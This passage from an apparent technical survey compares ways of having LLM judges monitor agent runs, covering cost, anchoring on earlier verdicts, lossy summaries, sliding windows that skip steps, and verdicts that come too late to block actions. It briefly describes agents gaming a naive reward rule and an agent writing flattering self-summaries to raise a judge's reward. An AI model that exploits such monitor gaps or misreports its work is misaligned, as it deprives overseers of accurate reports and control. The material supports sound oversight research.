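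### A conversation that stays open

In an open session, the judge receives its instructions and the first step and writes a verdict. The program then adds the second step to the same conversation, the judge writes another verdict, and so on until the run ends. The program only adds new text, so the judge seems to read every step once.

On a developer's own machine this is nearly true, as long as the key-value cache stays in memory between steps. But a provider's customer still pays to read every earlier token from the cache with each new message. The session therefore costs about the same as re-reading everything from a cache, plus the cost of keeping the old verdicts. If cache writes cost 1.25 times the input price and cache reads cost 0.1 times, the 200-step example costs 3.62 million units, or 3.40 million if the program leaves each verdict out of the next prompt. If the judge writes 2,000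 tokens of reasoning with each verdict and the session keeps them, the cost rises to 7.8 million units.

The old verdicts can also influence the new ones. Suppose the agent invents an order number at step 20, and the judge misses the error and labels the step sound. When the agent uses the number again at step 40, the conversation contains both the number and a verdict approving it, which makes the judge more likely to approve it again. Psychologists call this effect anchoring. One missed error could then lead to a series of wrong verdicts.

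Independent verdicts like those in *Counsel* avoid this, because each prompt contains the history but no earlier verdicts. Once a run is finished, the judges can also evaluate all the steps at the same time. But their verdicts can contradict each other. For example, a judge may approve a step and later fault the agent for relying on it. A developer can test how much anchoring matters by planting a wrong verdict in the conversation and checking whether the following verdicts change.

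### A number at every step boundary

A trained scorer avoids both the repeated reading and the old verdicts. It is a language model with an extra layer that turns the model's internal result at a given position into a number. The developer trains the model so that these numbers match labels for each step, such as human marks of right and wrong. A program then marks the end of every step, runs the record through the model and takes the number at each mark. One prefill of 302,000 tokens gives all 200 scores, with no decoding.

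It may seem that a model reading the whole record would let the end of the run affect its score for the beginning. Causal attention, the rule that a token can draw only on itself and earlier tokens, prevents this. If step $k$ ends at token $t_k$, its score has the form

$$s_k = f(x_1, x_2, \ldots, x_{t_k}),$$

where no token after $t_k$ appears. Cutting the record off after step $k$, or continuing it differently, leaves $s_k$ unchanged. The single pass therefore gives the same 200 numbers, apart from rounding, as 200 separate prompts that each stop at a different step. The scorer can also work during the run by keeping its cache and processing each step as it arrives. This makes it compatible with MONA, whose overseer must not see the consequences of a step.

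Causal attention doesn't prevent leaks from information that the developer puts too early in the record. If a heading at the top gives the number of steps in the run or whether it succeeded, that information can affect every score. A score read at the end of a step also takes the action's result into account, because the step includes that result. A guardrail therefore has to use a score read at the end of the action's text, before the action runs.

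The main disadvantage is that the scorer must be trained. Fan, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Models Are General-Purpose Process Reward Models*, point out that trained scorers need step labels from the domain where they will be used, and that they transfer poorly to other domains. A developer also can't change the criterion by rewriting a prompt, because the scorer learned it in training.

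A scorer cannot reason in writing before it answers, and the evidence on how much this lowers accuracy is mixed. When Zhang and colleagues stopped asking for reasons in their judges' prompts, accuracy fell. For a judge that went through short logs one step at a time, accuracy at finding the faulty step fell by 4.4%.

In *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) got a different result when they switched off a model's reasoning and compared two ways of getting a score from it. In one, the model wrote a number. In the other, a program read the probabilities the model gave to "yes" and "no" as its first word. Rankings based on the written numbers failed to put 49.6% of the most useful actions at the top, compared with 41.8% for rankings based on the probabilities. So a score read from the model's probabilities can be more accurate than one it writes, although neither was very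 accurate here.

### All the verdicts in one request

The third design needs no training. After the run ends, the developer sends the complete record once and asks for a list of verdicts. On Claude Opus 5, reading the 200-step example costs $1.51 and writing the verdicts costs $0.50, for a total of $2.01. A judge that re-reads everything from a cache costs $17.51. The design works with any model whose context window can hold the record, and the developer can change the criteria by editing the prompt.

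In this design, the model reads the whole run before it starts writing, so causal attention doesn't hide later steps. When the model judges step 12, the end of the run is already in its context. It also writes its verdicts one after another, so each can influence the next, as in an open session. And it has to find each of the 200 steps in a very long text.

### Who&When and the price of an exact answer

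Zhang and colleagues made the first direct comparison between reading a log once and reading it many times. They used Who&When, their collection of failures, which also records the agent responsible for each failure, and tested three methods with GPT-4o, a model from 2024. The first method gave the judge the whole log in one request and asked for the agent and the step. The second showed the judge the history up to each step in turn and asked whether the newest step contained an error. The third was a binary search, in which the judge chose the half of the log more likely to contain the error, then saw only that half and chose again until one step was left.

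The main results come from 58 failures of Magentic-One, a hand-built system of five agents. They are averages over tests run with and without the task's correct answer in the prompt.

| Method | Tokens per log | Correct agent | Correct step |
|---|---|---|---|
| One request with the whole log | 17,106 | 57.02% | 4.39% |
| Binary search | 34,659 | 43.97% | 6.90% |
| Step by step | 87,720 | 35.96% | 7.90% |

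Judging the log in a single request took the least compute and was best at finding the responsible agent. Judging step by step was best at finding the exact step, but no method did this well. Random guessing would find the right step 4.16% of the time. The step-by-step judge found the exact step in four or five logs and the single-request judge in two or three, which is only weak evidence that judging step by step is better at this.

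The step-by-step judge's measured token use is about five times that of one reading because it stops as soon as it reports an error. If it re-read the history at every step of a 50-step log, it would use about 26 times as many tokens as one reading. A judge that stops at step $i$ of $n$ reads about $i(i+1)/(2n)$ times as much as one reading takes, so on a 50-step log a ratio of five corresponds to stopping at step 22. Binary search takes about twice as many tokens as one reading because each prompt is half as long as the previous one, and the sum $1 + \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{4} + \ldots$ approaches two.

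Stopping early also makes false alarms more harmful. A judge that wrongly reports an error at 5% of sound steps would have a 38% chance of reaching an error at step 20, and less than a 1% chance of reaching one at step 100. Zhang and colleagues told their judge not to be too critical, but their results fit this pattern. They divided the Magentic-One logs into five groups by length, from 5–17 steps to 93–130. All three methods became less accurate as the logs got longer, and the step-by-step method declined most sharply. In the longest group, all three almost never found the exact step.

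The single request did better when an approximate answer was enough. It came within five steps of the right answer in 43.1% of cases, compared with 33.6% for the step-by-step judge. A developer who plans to look at that part of the log anyway may prefer the single request, which reads each step only once.

### What another reading can add

Who&When offers some evidence that reading a log more than once helps. Zhang and colleagues combined two of their methods, first asking for the responsible agent in a single request and then going through that agent's actions step by step. The combined method found the exact step in 12.28% of cases, compared with 7.90% for the step-by-step method alone. It also used the most tokens of any method, at 149,177 per log.

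The second stage alone used about 132,000 tokens, more than the ordinary step-by-step method, even though it had fewer steps to judge. This is probably because it no longer stopped at false alarms in the other agents' steps and so got further into the log. The improvement may therefore come as much from avoiding those false alarms as from the extra reading.

A different model can also make up for fewer readings. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 found the exact step in 10.34% of cases with a single request, more than GPT-4o found by going step by step. But going step by step raised o1's result to 13.79%. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 did slightly worse than GPT-4o with both methods.

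These models are now old, so the results are weak evidence of how accurate a judge would be today. In a 2026 cost comparison, Fan and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 5 and Jev, a model built to answer questions with probabilities, on samples from four benchmarks for locating errors, including 180 items from Who&When. Claude named the earliest wrong step in one request, at a cost of $10.70 to $27.20 per 1,000 items depending on the benchmark, while Jev scored every step for 6 to 73 cents. Jev answered in about 0.3 seconds and Claude in 7 to 10. The comparison doesn't cover accuracy, so it can't show whether the cheaper judge was accurate enough.

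Who&When also doesn't establish why the step-by-step judge was better at finding the exact step. Zhang and colleagues suggest that models have trouble finding one detail in a long text. But the tasks also differed, since the single request was for one error somewhere in the log, while the step-by-step judge had to consider each step in turn. If this explains the difference in accuracy, a judge could read the log once and still answer a separate question about every step.

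### A single request for a whole computer session

*OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses such a judge. The paper introduces a benchmark for agents that operate a computer through its screen, with 305 tasks, each divided into subgoals that the agent has to complete in order. For every step, human annotators recorded which subgoal the agent was working on, whether that subgoal was feasible, whether the step made progress and whether it completed the subgoal. This took more than 5,000 hours and produced 67,264 labels.

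The language-model judge answers the same four questions for every step in a single request. Judging an average run, which has 55 steps with a screenshot each, takes 144,566 input tokens. Re-reading the history at every step of a run that long would take about 4.1 million. Even a single request can be difficult to send, because with hundreds of screenshots it can reach 500 megabytes. Wang and colleagues got the single-request method to work only with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models. Claude, Gemini and open models returned errors about the size of the request, the number of images or the context window.

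The best judge, GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest reasoning effort, was close to human accuracy on two of the four questions. The scores below are macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 100 and gives the "yes" and "no" labels equal weight, even when one is rare. The human scores come from reviewers who labelled the runs independently.

| Question about each step | Judge | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Which subgoal is the agent working on? | 97.0 | 98.4 |
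| Is the subgoal feasible? | 61.9 | 91.6 |
| Does the step make progress? | 74.7 | 94.1 |
| Does the step complete the subgoal? | 94.3 | 97.6 |

The judge can therefore find its place in a long record and detect when the agent has finished something. It does much better than GPT-4o did on Who&When, but its task is easier in one respect because it has a list of subgoals to check against. It does worst on feasibility and progress, and judging whether a step makes progress is closest to what a step judge usually has to do.

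Wang and colleagues suspect that these two questions are more subjective. A step that adds a feature but introduces a bug could reasonably count as progress or not. Subjectivity can only be part of the explanation, because the human reviewers still agreed with the annotators most of the time. The scores compare models and reasoning efforts, all with a single request, so they don't show whether a judge that re-read the history at every step would do better.

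Reading each step only once makes longer reasoning affordable. Judging all 305 tasks with GPT-5.6 Sol cost $188.99 without reasoning and $249.60 (about 82 cents per task) at the highest reasoning effort. The average score over the four questions rose from 74.8 to 82.0. The smallest model, GPT-5.6 Luna, reached 75.7 at its highest effort for $15.45, or about 5 cents per task.

### Many questions about one record

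Jev, the cheap judge in Fan and colleagues' cost comparison, is a decision model, which answers a question about a text with a choice or a probability instead of prose. It costs $0.042 per million input tokens and nothing for output, so a developer can afford to score every step during training, when an agent makes thousands of attempts.

Fan and colleagues sent Jev the log of a finished attempt with up to 24 questions, each asking whether a particular step made progress. A 50-step attempt takes three requests. Liu and colleagues used the same model but sent the whole attempt in a separate request for each action. This requires even more reading than an ordinary step-by-step judge, which reads only the history up to each step. In the 200-step example, it would take 60.4 million tokens, about twice the ordinary judge's 30.55 million.

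Asking 24 questions at a time would reduce this to nine requests and about 3 million tokens, including the step text repeated in the questions. The total still grows with the square of the number of steps, because a longer run needs more requests as well as longer ones. But for long runs, the total is about a twelfth of what a step-by-step judge reads.

Both groups trained small agents on two simulations: ALFWorld, where an agent carries out household tasks through text commands, and WebShop, where it shops online. Each training run involved 19,200 attempts. For agents of the same size, the judge cost:

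| Judge | Questions per request | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 1 | $30.07, up to 30 steps per attempt | $22.21, up to 15 steps |
| Fan and colleagues | Up to 24 | About $19, up to 50 steps per attempt | About $6, up to 15 steps |

On WebShop, where the limit on steps was the same, asking the questions together cost a little over a quarter as much. This isn't a controlled comparison, because Fan and colleagues also shortened the web pages in the log.

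At these prices, the choice of model can affect the cost more than the number of readings does. If Jev could take prompts as long as those in the 200-step example, using it to re-read the history at every step without a cache would cost $1.28, less than reading the record once with Claude Opus 5. The saving is useful only if the cheaper model judges well enough.

Jev's scores seem to help in training. Fan and colleagues added them to GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that compares several attempts at a task and normally gives every step of an attempt the same credit. With the scores, steps within an attempt could receive different credit. Success on ALFWorld rose from 66.3% to 90.0% in familiar rooms and from 63.7% to 92.9% in new ones. On WebShop, it rose from 59.1% to 72.2%.

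One free alternative to Jev's scores was a simple rule that gave credit to every valid action that had some effect and wasn't a repeat. It failed because the agent learned to keep looking around. After 60 rounds of training, the agent completed 11.4% of tasks in familiar rooms, compared with 37.1% for ordinary GRPO and 72.1% with Jev's scores.

Good results in training don't show that individual verdicts are reliable. Liu and colleagues tested how often six judges put the actions that achieved a subgoal at the top of their rankings for an attempt. Even the best judge missed 36.5% of those actions. Training can work despite many such mistakes because it combines scores from thousands of attempts, but a guardrail has to decide on one action at a time.

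### What a judge gains from hindsight

Both groups let the judge see the whole attempt, and Fan and colleagues also told it whether the attempt had succeeded. They checked on ALFWorld whether knowing the outcome led the judge to give high scores to every step of a successful attempt. The kind of action explained 39% of the variation in the scores, while the outcome explained only 7%, and actions with no effect got the same low score in successful and failed attempts.

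Liu and colleagues directly tested what seeing later steps adds. They trained four agents on each simulation with scores from Jev. The judge saw either the history up to the action or the whole attempt, and assessed either whether the task would succeed or whether the action had helped. The table shows the share of tasks the trained agents completed.

| What the judge saw | What it had to say | ALFWorld | WebShop |
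|---|---|---|---|
| No judge, ordinary GRPO | – | 72.8% | 56.8% |
| History only | Will the task succeed? | 79.0% | 67.7% |
| History only | Did the action help? | 78.3% | 66.6% |
| Whole attempt | Will the task succeed? | 69.3% | 68.3% |
| Whole attempt | Did the action help? | 82.9% | 71.4% |

Hindsight was most useful when the judge had to say whether the action had helped. On ALFWorld, asking a judge with hindsight whether the task would succeed gave worse results than using no judge. Once the judge can see how an attempt ended, the answer to that question is the same for every step. When asked it with hindsight, Jev scored actions that achieved a subgoal only 0.05 higher than actions that did nothing, on a scale from 0 to 1. The difference was 0.36 when Jev had to say whether the action had helped.

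Letting the judge see later steps added between four and five percentage points on each simulation. A judge that saw only the history still provided most of the improvement over ordinary GRPO, a little over half on ALFWorld and two thirds on WebShop. The exact shares are uncertain because Liu and colleagues took the GRPO figures from another paper and tested each trained agent three times without repeating the training. Attempts were also limited to 30 actions, so the value of hindsight could be quite different over 200 steps.

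One example shows how seeing later steps changes the judge's scores. An agent had to put a heated mug in a cabinet. It put the mug in cold, took it out, heated it in the microwave and put it back. With only the history, Jev scored the mistaken first placement 0.79, going to the microwave 0.23 and opening it 0.20. With the whole attempt in view, the placement fell to 0.60, while going to the microwave rose to 0.50 and opening it to 0.76. Seeing the later steps corrected much of the error, but the mistaken placement still scored higher than going to the microwave.

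### Verdicts that come too late

A judge that relies on later steps can't approve an action before it runs. This rules out judging all the steps in a single request at the end for any agent that can cause irreversible harm. If each step takes 30 seconds, a judge that waits for the end of a 200-step run judges step 5 more than an hour and a half after the action. That is still soon enough for training or for finding the cause of a failure.

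An open session and a one-pass scorer can both judge an action in time to block it, but they have to do so without hindsight. Liu and colleagues consider decision models less suitable for this use. For example, if Jev had been a guardrail that blocked every action scoring below 0.4, it would have let the agent put the cold mug in the cabinet and then stopped it from taking the mug out to heat it.

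## The case for replacing old steps with a summary

A model can write a short summary of what the agent has found, tried and planned, and the judge can read that summary and the newest step instead of the full history. The prompt stays about the same length however long the run gets, so the total the judge reads grows linearly with the number of steps. The judge can also approve an action before it runs.

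People who favour summaries think that a judge needs the agent's findings and plans, and that the raw record presents them poorly. An agent answering a research question might open 30 web pages to find three facts. At step 150, the judge needs those facts, the open questions and the current plan, and the rest of the pages makes them harder to find. In *PRInTS*, Lee, Prasad and colleagues (2025) argue that long raw histories make a judge's scores noisier. If they are right, a good summary can make verdicts more accurate and reduce the compute they require.

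But a summary has to leave things out before anyone knows which details will matter, and it could omit the message in which the customer gave the order number, #W2378156.

### A summary rewritten at every step

PRInTS is a judge for agents that answer questions by searching the web, reading pages and running code. One model does two jobs, scoring the agent's next step and keeping the summary up to date:

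$$\hat g_t = f_I(x_t), \qquad h_t = f_S(x_t).$$

Here $x_t$ is everything the model reads at step $t$: the question the agent has to answer, the previous summary $h_{t-1}$, the latest tool response, and the agent's new reasoning and tool call. The function $f_I$ uses these inputs to produce the score $\hat g_t$, and $f_S$ uses them to produce the next summary, $h_t$. The summary is recursive because the model computes each version from the previous one and the newest text, without rereading older steps.

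At each step, the agent proposes four candidate steps. The judge scores each one, the program runs the tool call from the one with the highest score, and the judge adds that step to the summary. The judge's inputs don't include the result of the new tool call until the next step, so the judge can update the summary while the tool is running.

The summary has six headings: confirmed knowledge, uncertainty, abandoned hypotheses, previous actions, current hypothesis and current action. The prompt tells the model to keep what is already there unless new information contradicts or replaces it, to justify anything it removes, and not to fill gaps by guessing.

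### Linear cost, if the summary stays short

If the summary has $S$ tokens, each prompt has about $C+S+L$. With one call to score the step and one to update the summary, the judge reads

$$2n\,(C+S+L)$$

tokens over the run. With a 1,000-token summary, the 200-step example takes 1.8 million tokens, about a seventeenth of the 30.55 million for re-reading the history. Doubling the run to 400 steps only doubles this to 3.6 million. If the agent proposes four candidates per step, the judge makes five calls per step and reads 4.5 million tokens instead of 122.2 million. It also writes 200,000 tokens of summary, ten times as much as the verdicts, so whether it costs less than a judge with a cache depends on the prices of written and cached tokens.

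The total grows linearly with the number of steps only if the summary stops growing. The PRInTS prompt specifies a concise summary but sets no length limit, and one of the summary's headings is for earlier tool calls and their main parameters. If each step added 30 tokens to that list, the summary would be 6,000 tokens longer by step 200. Over the run, the judge would read about 1.2 million more tokens and write 600,000 more, because it rewrites the whole summary at every step. A hard limit would prevent this, but the model would have to leave out some information.

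Each rewrite can also lose information. Suppose the customer names the order at step 10 and the agent requests its details at step 150. The summary has to keep the order number through 140 rewrites. If each rewrite has a 99% chance of keeping it, there is a 24% chance that it will still be there at step 150. At 99.9%, the chance is 87%. Real losses won't be independent, as this calculation assumes, but a long run still needs a very reliable summarizer.

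### Training one model for both jobs

Lee and colleagues trained PRInTS to predict information gain, which is how much a step raises the agent's chance of reaching the right answer. To measure it, they had Qwen3-32B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, finish the task $M$ times from the point just before the step and $M$ times from the point just after it. If $m_{t-1}$ and $m_t$ are the shares of correct answers, the step's information gain is

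$$g_t = (m_t - m_{t-1})\times \frac{M}{2}.$$

They used eight trials, so the gain runs from −4 to 4.

In one of their examples, the agent had to find the city where the director of a documentary about Frank Zappa took part in an event in July 1965. The agent thought the director had been too young to take part then, or not yet born. One candidate step was to look up his date of birth, which raised the success rate from 50% to 87.5%, for a gain of 1.5. The other was to assume the question was wrong and search for the premiere of a different film. No trial succeeded after that step, for a gain of −2.

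The training data consists of pairs like this one. At each point, Lee and colleagues picked two next steps from the trials, one that had led to a correct answer and another at random. They measured the gain of both and labelled the step with the higher gain as better. The better step became the starting point for the next pair. They discarded steps after which the trials always or never succeeded. This gave 2,294 pairs from 4,344 questions. Measuring the gains for one pair takes 16 trials, so these pairs needed about 36,700 agent runs.

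Eight trials give only a rough estimate of a step's success rate, but that is usually enough to tell which step is better. In a check on 400 questions, using 4 trials instead of 32 changed the order of a pair 3.6% of the time, and using 16 changed it 1.8% of the time.

The judge itself is a version of Qwen3 with 4 billion parameters, an eighth of the size of the model that ran the trials. It learned to score through reinforcement learning. For each step, it wrote an analysis and a score, and its reward was

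$$r = 1 - \frac{|g - \hat g|}{M} + w\,r_c, \qquad w = \frac{g^{+} - g^{-}}{M}.$$

The first part rewards a score close to the measured gain. The term $r_c$, which runs from −1 to 1, rewards the model for scoring the better step of the pair higher. The weight $w$ is smaller when the two gains are closer, because a small difference may be due to chance. It is 0.44 for the Zappa pair and 0.06 for a pair whose gains differ by half a point.

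The small model learned to summarize by reproducing summaries that Qwen3-32B had written for every step. Training alternated between summarizing and scoring four times and took 16 hours on eight graphics processors. *A History-Aware Visually Grounded Critic for Computer Use Agents* (2026) also combines the two skills. Of its 52,000 training examples, 20,000 teach the critic to track the state of the run and the other 32,000 teach it to find errors in actions.

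Training one model to both summarize and score seems to help. Lee and colleagues compared PRInTS with a pair of models in which Qwen3-32B wrote the summaries and a 4-billion-parameter model, trained only to score, used them. Agents guided by PRInTS answered 47.2% of questions correctly, compared with 42.9% for the pair, even though the pair had a much larger summarizer. The two setups differ in both the summarizer and the scorer's training, so it's unclear which made the difference. Neither setup's training rewarded a summary for leading to accurate scores.

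The use of trials matters if PRInTS is to serve as an overseer for MONA. The judge doesn't see what follows the step it is scoring, but it learned to score from what followed similar steps. Approval based on trials was the problem in Farquhar and colleagues' loan experiment.

### Results with three agents

Lee and colleagues tested PRInTS on three sets of questions that require several searches: 300 from FRAMES, 103 from GAIA and 247 from WebWalkerQA. The agent proposed four candidates at each step and took the one that PRInTS scored highest. The table gives the average share of correct answers over three runs. They also trained StepWiser, an earlier kind of judge that labels each step only as effective or not, on the same data and from the same small model as PRInTS.

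| Agent | Alone | With StepWiser | With PRInTS | Gain from PRInTS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 29.5% | 31.0% | 38.8% | 9.3 points |
| Tongyi DeepResearch, trained for web research | 62.9% | 62.8% | 66.8% | 3.9 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (GAIA only) | 40.0% | 41.5% | 44.0% | 4.0 points |

A small judge helped three quite different agents, two of which were much better at these tasks than the model that ran the trials. Choosing the candidate with the highest model confidence, which needs no judge, raised Qwen3-32B's score to 32.8% but lowered DeepResearch's to 55.0%.

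These figures don't show how much of the gain came from the summary, because PRInTS also differs from StepWiser in giving a graded score and in learning from pairs. In a separate test, PRInTS did better with its summary than with the full history, which suggests that the summary helped. The averages give each difficulty level of a benchmark the same weight, so the hardest GAIA level, with about a dozen questions, counts as much as all 300 questions from FRAMES. All three agents date from 2025 and are well behind current models.

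On the middle level of GAIA, accuracy rose by 3.8 points with four candidates and by 8.9 with eight, but fell with 16. With that many, PRInTS often scored another promising search above a candidate that gave the right answer, and the agent ran out of steps. In one run, the agent correctly guessed "mice", but PRInTS gave the answer a lower score for lack of evidence. A guardrail may need this caution, but here it made runs longer and sometimes kept the agent from giving a correct answer.

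### A summary plus the latest steps in full

*GUI-PRA* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a judge for agents that operate a phone through its screen. The judge's prompt contains a fixed number of the latest steps in full and a one-sentence summary of everything before them. It also contains the previous action and the judge's score for it, to keep the scores consistent. The judge can call tools that identify what is on the screen.

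The judge's prompt stays short, but the summary may not reduce the total amount of reading. Xiong and colleagues define the summarizer as computing the sentence from all the earlier steps, whereas PRInTS starts from the previous summary. If the summarizer follows their definition literally at every step, the quadratic reading moves from the judge to the summarizer, which would read close to 30 million tokens in the 200-step example. GUI-PRA shortens the prompt to improve accuracy, because models tend to overlook information in the middle of a long one.

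On AndroidWorld, a set of 116 phone tasks, a small agent completed 11.6% of tasks alone, 19.0% with an ordinary judge that read the whole history, and 21.1% with GUI-PRA. When Xiong and colleagues replaced GUI-PRA's memory with the raw history, the completion rate fell to 17.2%. On the 36 tasks of medium difficulty, it fell from 9.7% to zero. They call this a catastrophic collapse, but it amounts to three or four tasks.

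Other results make the role of the summary less clear. When the same judge supervised an agent from a different family of models, GUI-PRA only matched the ordinary judge, at 18.1%. Its largest gain over the ordinary judge, almost ten points, came on a benchmark whose tasks never leave one page. Those tasks are unlikely to have long histories, so the tools for reading the screen probably explain more of that gain than the summary does.

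### Fewer rewrites and structured notes

Rewriting the summary every ten steps instead of every step keeps much of the saving and loses less information. Between rewrites, new steps accumulate after the summary, so the judge can read most of the prompt from a cache. In the 200-step example, the judge and summarizer would read 2.6 million tokens instead of 1.8 million, but the summarizer would write only 20,000 tokens instead of 200,000. By step 150, an order number from step 10 would have gone through 14 rewrites instead of 140. If each rewrite had a 99% chance of keeping the number, its chance of still being in the summary would rise from 24% to 87%.

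Writing a separate summary for each step avoids rewriting, so facts in a summary can't be lost later. The agent in *AgentBrew* (2026) gets the last three steps in full and a summary of under 500 words for each earlier step. But the list of summaries keeps growing. If each were a tenth as long as its step, the list would reach 30,000 tokens by step 200 of the example, and the total number of tokens read would again grow with the square of the number of steps, though with a much smaller constant.

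Fixed headings can make omissions less likely, because the summarizer has to fill in each one. *Efficient SWE Agent Benchmarking via Trajectory-Aware Evaluation* (2026) condenses the runs of coding agents under four headings: the task's goal, the files and other context the agent explored, the edits it made, and an overview of its path. A checklist is shorter still. Web-Shepherd, one of the judges that Lee and colleagues used for comparison, splits a task into subgoals and marks each one as done, not done or in progress. It raised the average score of Qwen3-32B by only half a point. A list of subgoals can show how far the agent has got, but it doesn't contain the facts needed to check the next step.

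Ordinary programs can write some of the notes without a language model. *BEAGLE* (2026) describes a system that imitates people learning to program. Before a judge evaluates one of these simulated learners, a program counts patterns such as exact repetitions and gives the judge a fact sheet. It does this because language models are poor at tracking scattered patterns over dozens of interactions. For a step judge, a program could list earlier tool calls that match the new one, which would show that the agent had already fetched the same order.

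*Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes a judge that compares the runs of coding agents. Fixed rules for each tool first shorten the outputs, preserving any error messages from the command line. A model summarizes an output only if it is still too long. Such rules are predictable and need little compute, but they shorten each step separately, so the history still grows unless it is also summarized.

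### Going back to the original steps

The harness usually keeps the full record, so a judge can read a summary and request the original of any step it needs to check. *Agentic Reward Modeling* (Cui, Huang et al., 2026) describes a judge with this design, VAGEN, which decides whether an agent that operates a computer has completed its task. VAGEN starts with the final screenshot and a short description of every action. It can then request the screenshot from any earlier step, run commands, or operate the computer itself.

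When Cui and colleagues gave VAGEN only the screenshot tool, it judged 78.5% of one agent's runs correctly and looked at an average of 5.4 screenshots per run. A judge that received up to 15 screenshots from the end of the run was right 77.2% of the time. With a weaker agent, the figures were 79.2% and 78.9%. Reading the summary and choosing which screenshots to view was therefore at least as accurate, with well under half the images. When VAGEN had every tool except the one for earlier screenshots, its accuracy fell from 83.1% to 80.5% for the stronger agent and from 85.0% to 82.2% for the weaker one. These are verdicts on whole runs, but a step judge could use the same method. Its total reading would still grow linearly with the number of steps if it could request only a few steps per verdict.

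Retrieval works only if the judge has a reason to look something up. *CyberEvolver* (2026) addresses this by keeping the original text of important results in the summary. Its summarizer marks those results as it works through a recorded run in chunks, and a program then puts their text back. A program could also search the full record for every name and number in a proposed action. For the request about order #W2378156, the search would find either the customer's message or nothing, and the judge wouldn't have to read any other old steps.

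### Who should write the summary

Many agents already summarize their own history when their context window fills up. A judge can save compute by using this summary instead of writing its own. But the agent writes the summary to continue the task, and a judge needs different information.

*Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) includes a prompt that tells the agent to test each fact with the question "will a later step read this and act differently?" and to drop the fact if the answer is no. Once the agent has calculated a total, it keeps the total and drops the numbers behind it. This is sensible for an agent, but if it added up three refunds incorrectly, a judge that reads the summary will see only the wrong total and have no way to check it.

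Researchers also evaluate these summaries by how well they help the agent. *CompactionRL* (2026) has a judge grade each summary from 0 to 5 on how faithful it is to the record and how useful it is for continuing the task. A summary could get full marks on both and still omit information needed to judge the agent's steps.

An agent's account of its work can also be wrong. Cui and colleagues compared a judge that saw only screenshots with one that also received the agent's text. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the agent, the text raised the judge's accuracy from 83.7% to 84.7%. With UI-TARS-1.5-7B, a much weaker agent, it lowered accuracy from 86.7% to 85.3%, which Cui and colleagues attribute to hallucinations in the agent's reasoning. These differences are weak evidence because they amount to only about four and five verdicts out of 361. The risk would be greater in training. If an agent's reward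 depends on a judge that reads the agent's own summary, the agent can earn a higher reward by writing a more flattering summary without doing better work.

A summary written by the judge, or by a separate model working for it, uses output tokens but can focus on what the judge has to check. For a customer-service agent, it could record every order number with its source, every change the agent has made and every unconfirmed claim. Existing prompts make little use of this. Even PRInTS tells its summarizer to keep what the agent needs for its next action, rather than what the judge has to check.

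What a summary should keep depends on the judging criterion. VAGEN's summarizer keeps the screen contents and the agent's actions, and discards the agent's plans and its diagnosis of errors. Without this filter, VAGEN's accuracy fell from 85.0% to 82.8% on runs by the weaker agent and hardly changed on runs by the stronger one. Discarding the reasoning suits a judge that only has to decide whether the task is complete. But faulty reasoning is one of the four kinds of error in Pisupati and colleagues' prompt, and a judge that looks for it needs a record of what the agent believed. PRInTS keeps the agent's hypotheses and uncertainties for this purpose.

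A judge's own summary can also preserve the judge's mistakes. Suppose the agent invents an order number at step 20 and the summarizer lists it under confirmed knowledge. Because the summarizer is instructed to keep earlier contents, the number stays until something contradicts it. A judge in an open session may be influenced by its earlier verdict, but it can still notice that the customer never gave the number, because it has the original text and not only the summary.

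## The case for showing the judge less and asking it less often

Writing a summary takes output tokens, and every rewrite can lose or distort a fact. A developer can avoid both problems by showing the judge only part of the original text and asking it for fewer verdicts. The judge can see only the latest steps, or only some kinds of text from the whole run, and it can skip steps that are unlikely to do harm.

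People who favour this approach think most of the history is irrelevant to most verdicts. Suppose an agent tries to post a file of passwords to an unknown website. The verdict depends on whether the user asked for this, but probably not on the 40 source files the agent has read. Many steps, such as reading a file or searching a folder, may also need no verdict because they change nothing.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an idea of how many steps a developer could leave unjudged. Its illustrative snapshot shows 10,000 actions by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, within the company. Of these, 9,280 ran without review in a sandbox, which limits the files and websites an agent can reach. The other 720 needed permission to go beyond the sandbox, and a second model judged them and refused seven.

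### The latest steps and the user's request

Pydantic's *Trajectory Judge*, part of a toolkit for building agents in Python, limits how much the judge sees and how often it runs. By default, it calls the judge after every tenth request to the agent's model, which usually means every tenth step. It shows the judge a window of at most 20,000 tokens of the conversation, including tool results.

When the conversation is longer than the window, the program keeps the user's request at the top and fills the rest with the most recent text. It shortens the request only if the request would fill more than half the window. Without this rule, a few large tool results could push the request out, and the judge would have nothing to compare the agent's work with.

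The judge either reports that the run is on track or writes a short correction, which the program adds to the agent's next request. The agent normally keeps working in the meantime, so the judge can't block an action. Pydantic leaves blocking to separate guardrails and recommends trying rule-based reminders before a judge, since they need no extra model call. A commercial model may be good enough to be the judge. According to Qiu and colleagues, SWE-PRM (2025) showed that such models can improve software-engineering agents when they judge the agents' steps.

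In the 200-step example, the window holds about 13 steps. A judge that used it at every step would read 4.28 million tokens, about a seventh of the 30.55 million it would read if it used the whole history each time. Running the windowed judge every ten steps reduces the total to 435,000 tokens, or 1.4 times the length of the record. Both windowed totals grow linearly with the number of steps.

Judging less often wouldn't achieve this on its own. A judge that read the whole history every ten steps would read 3.19 million tokens. Judging every $m$ steps reduces the quadratic term from about $Ln^2/2$ to about $Ln^2/(2m)$, but doubling the length of a long run still roughly quadruples the number of tokens read.

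The window also has to be large enough to cover every step since the last check. Ten steps of 1,500 tokens total 15,000 tokens, so with Pydantic's default settings each window slightly overlaps the previous one. If the steps averaged more than 2,000 tokens, some would fall between two windows and the judge would never see them. A single large file can have the same effect.

Keeping the request at the top preserves order number #W2378156 only if the customer gave it in that request. In a longer exchange, each message from the customer usually starts a new run of the agent, and the program drops text from earlier runs first. If the customer gave the number two messages ago, it may no longer be in the window.

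### Dropping old steps in blocks

Sliding the window at every step breaks the cache match each time. OpenAI's *Developer notes on the Realtime API* also warn about this.

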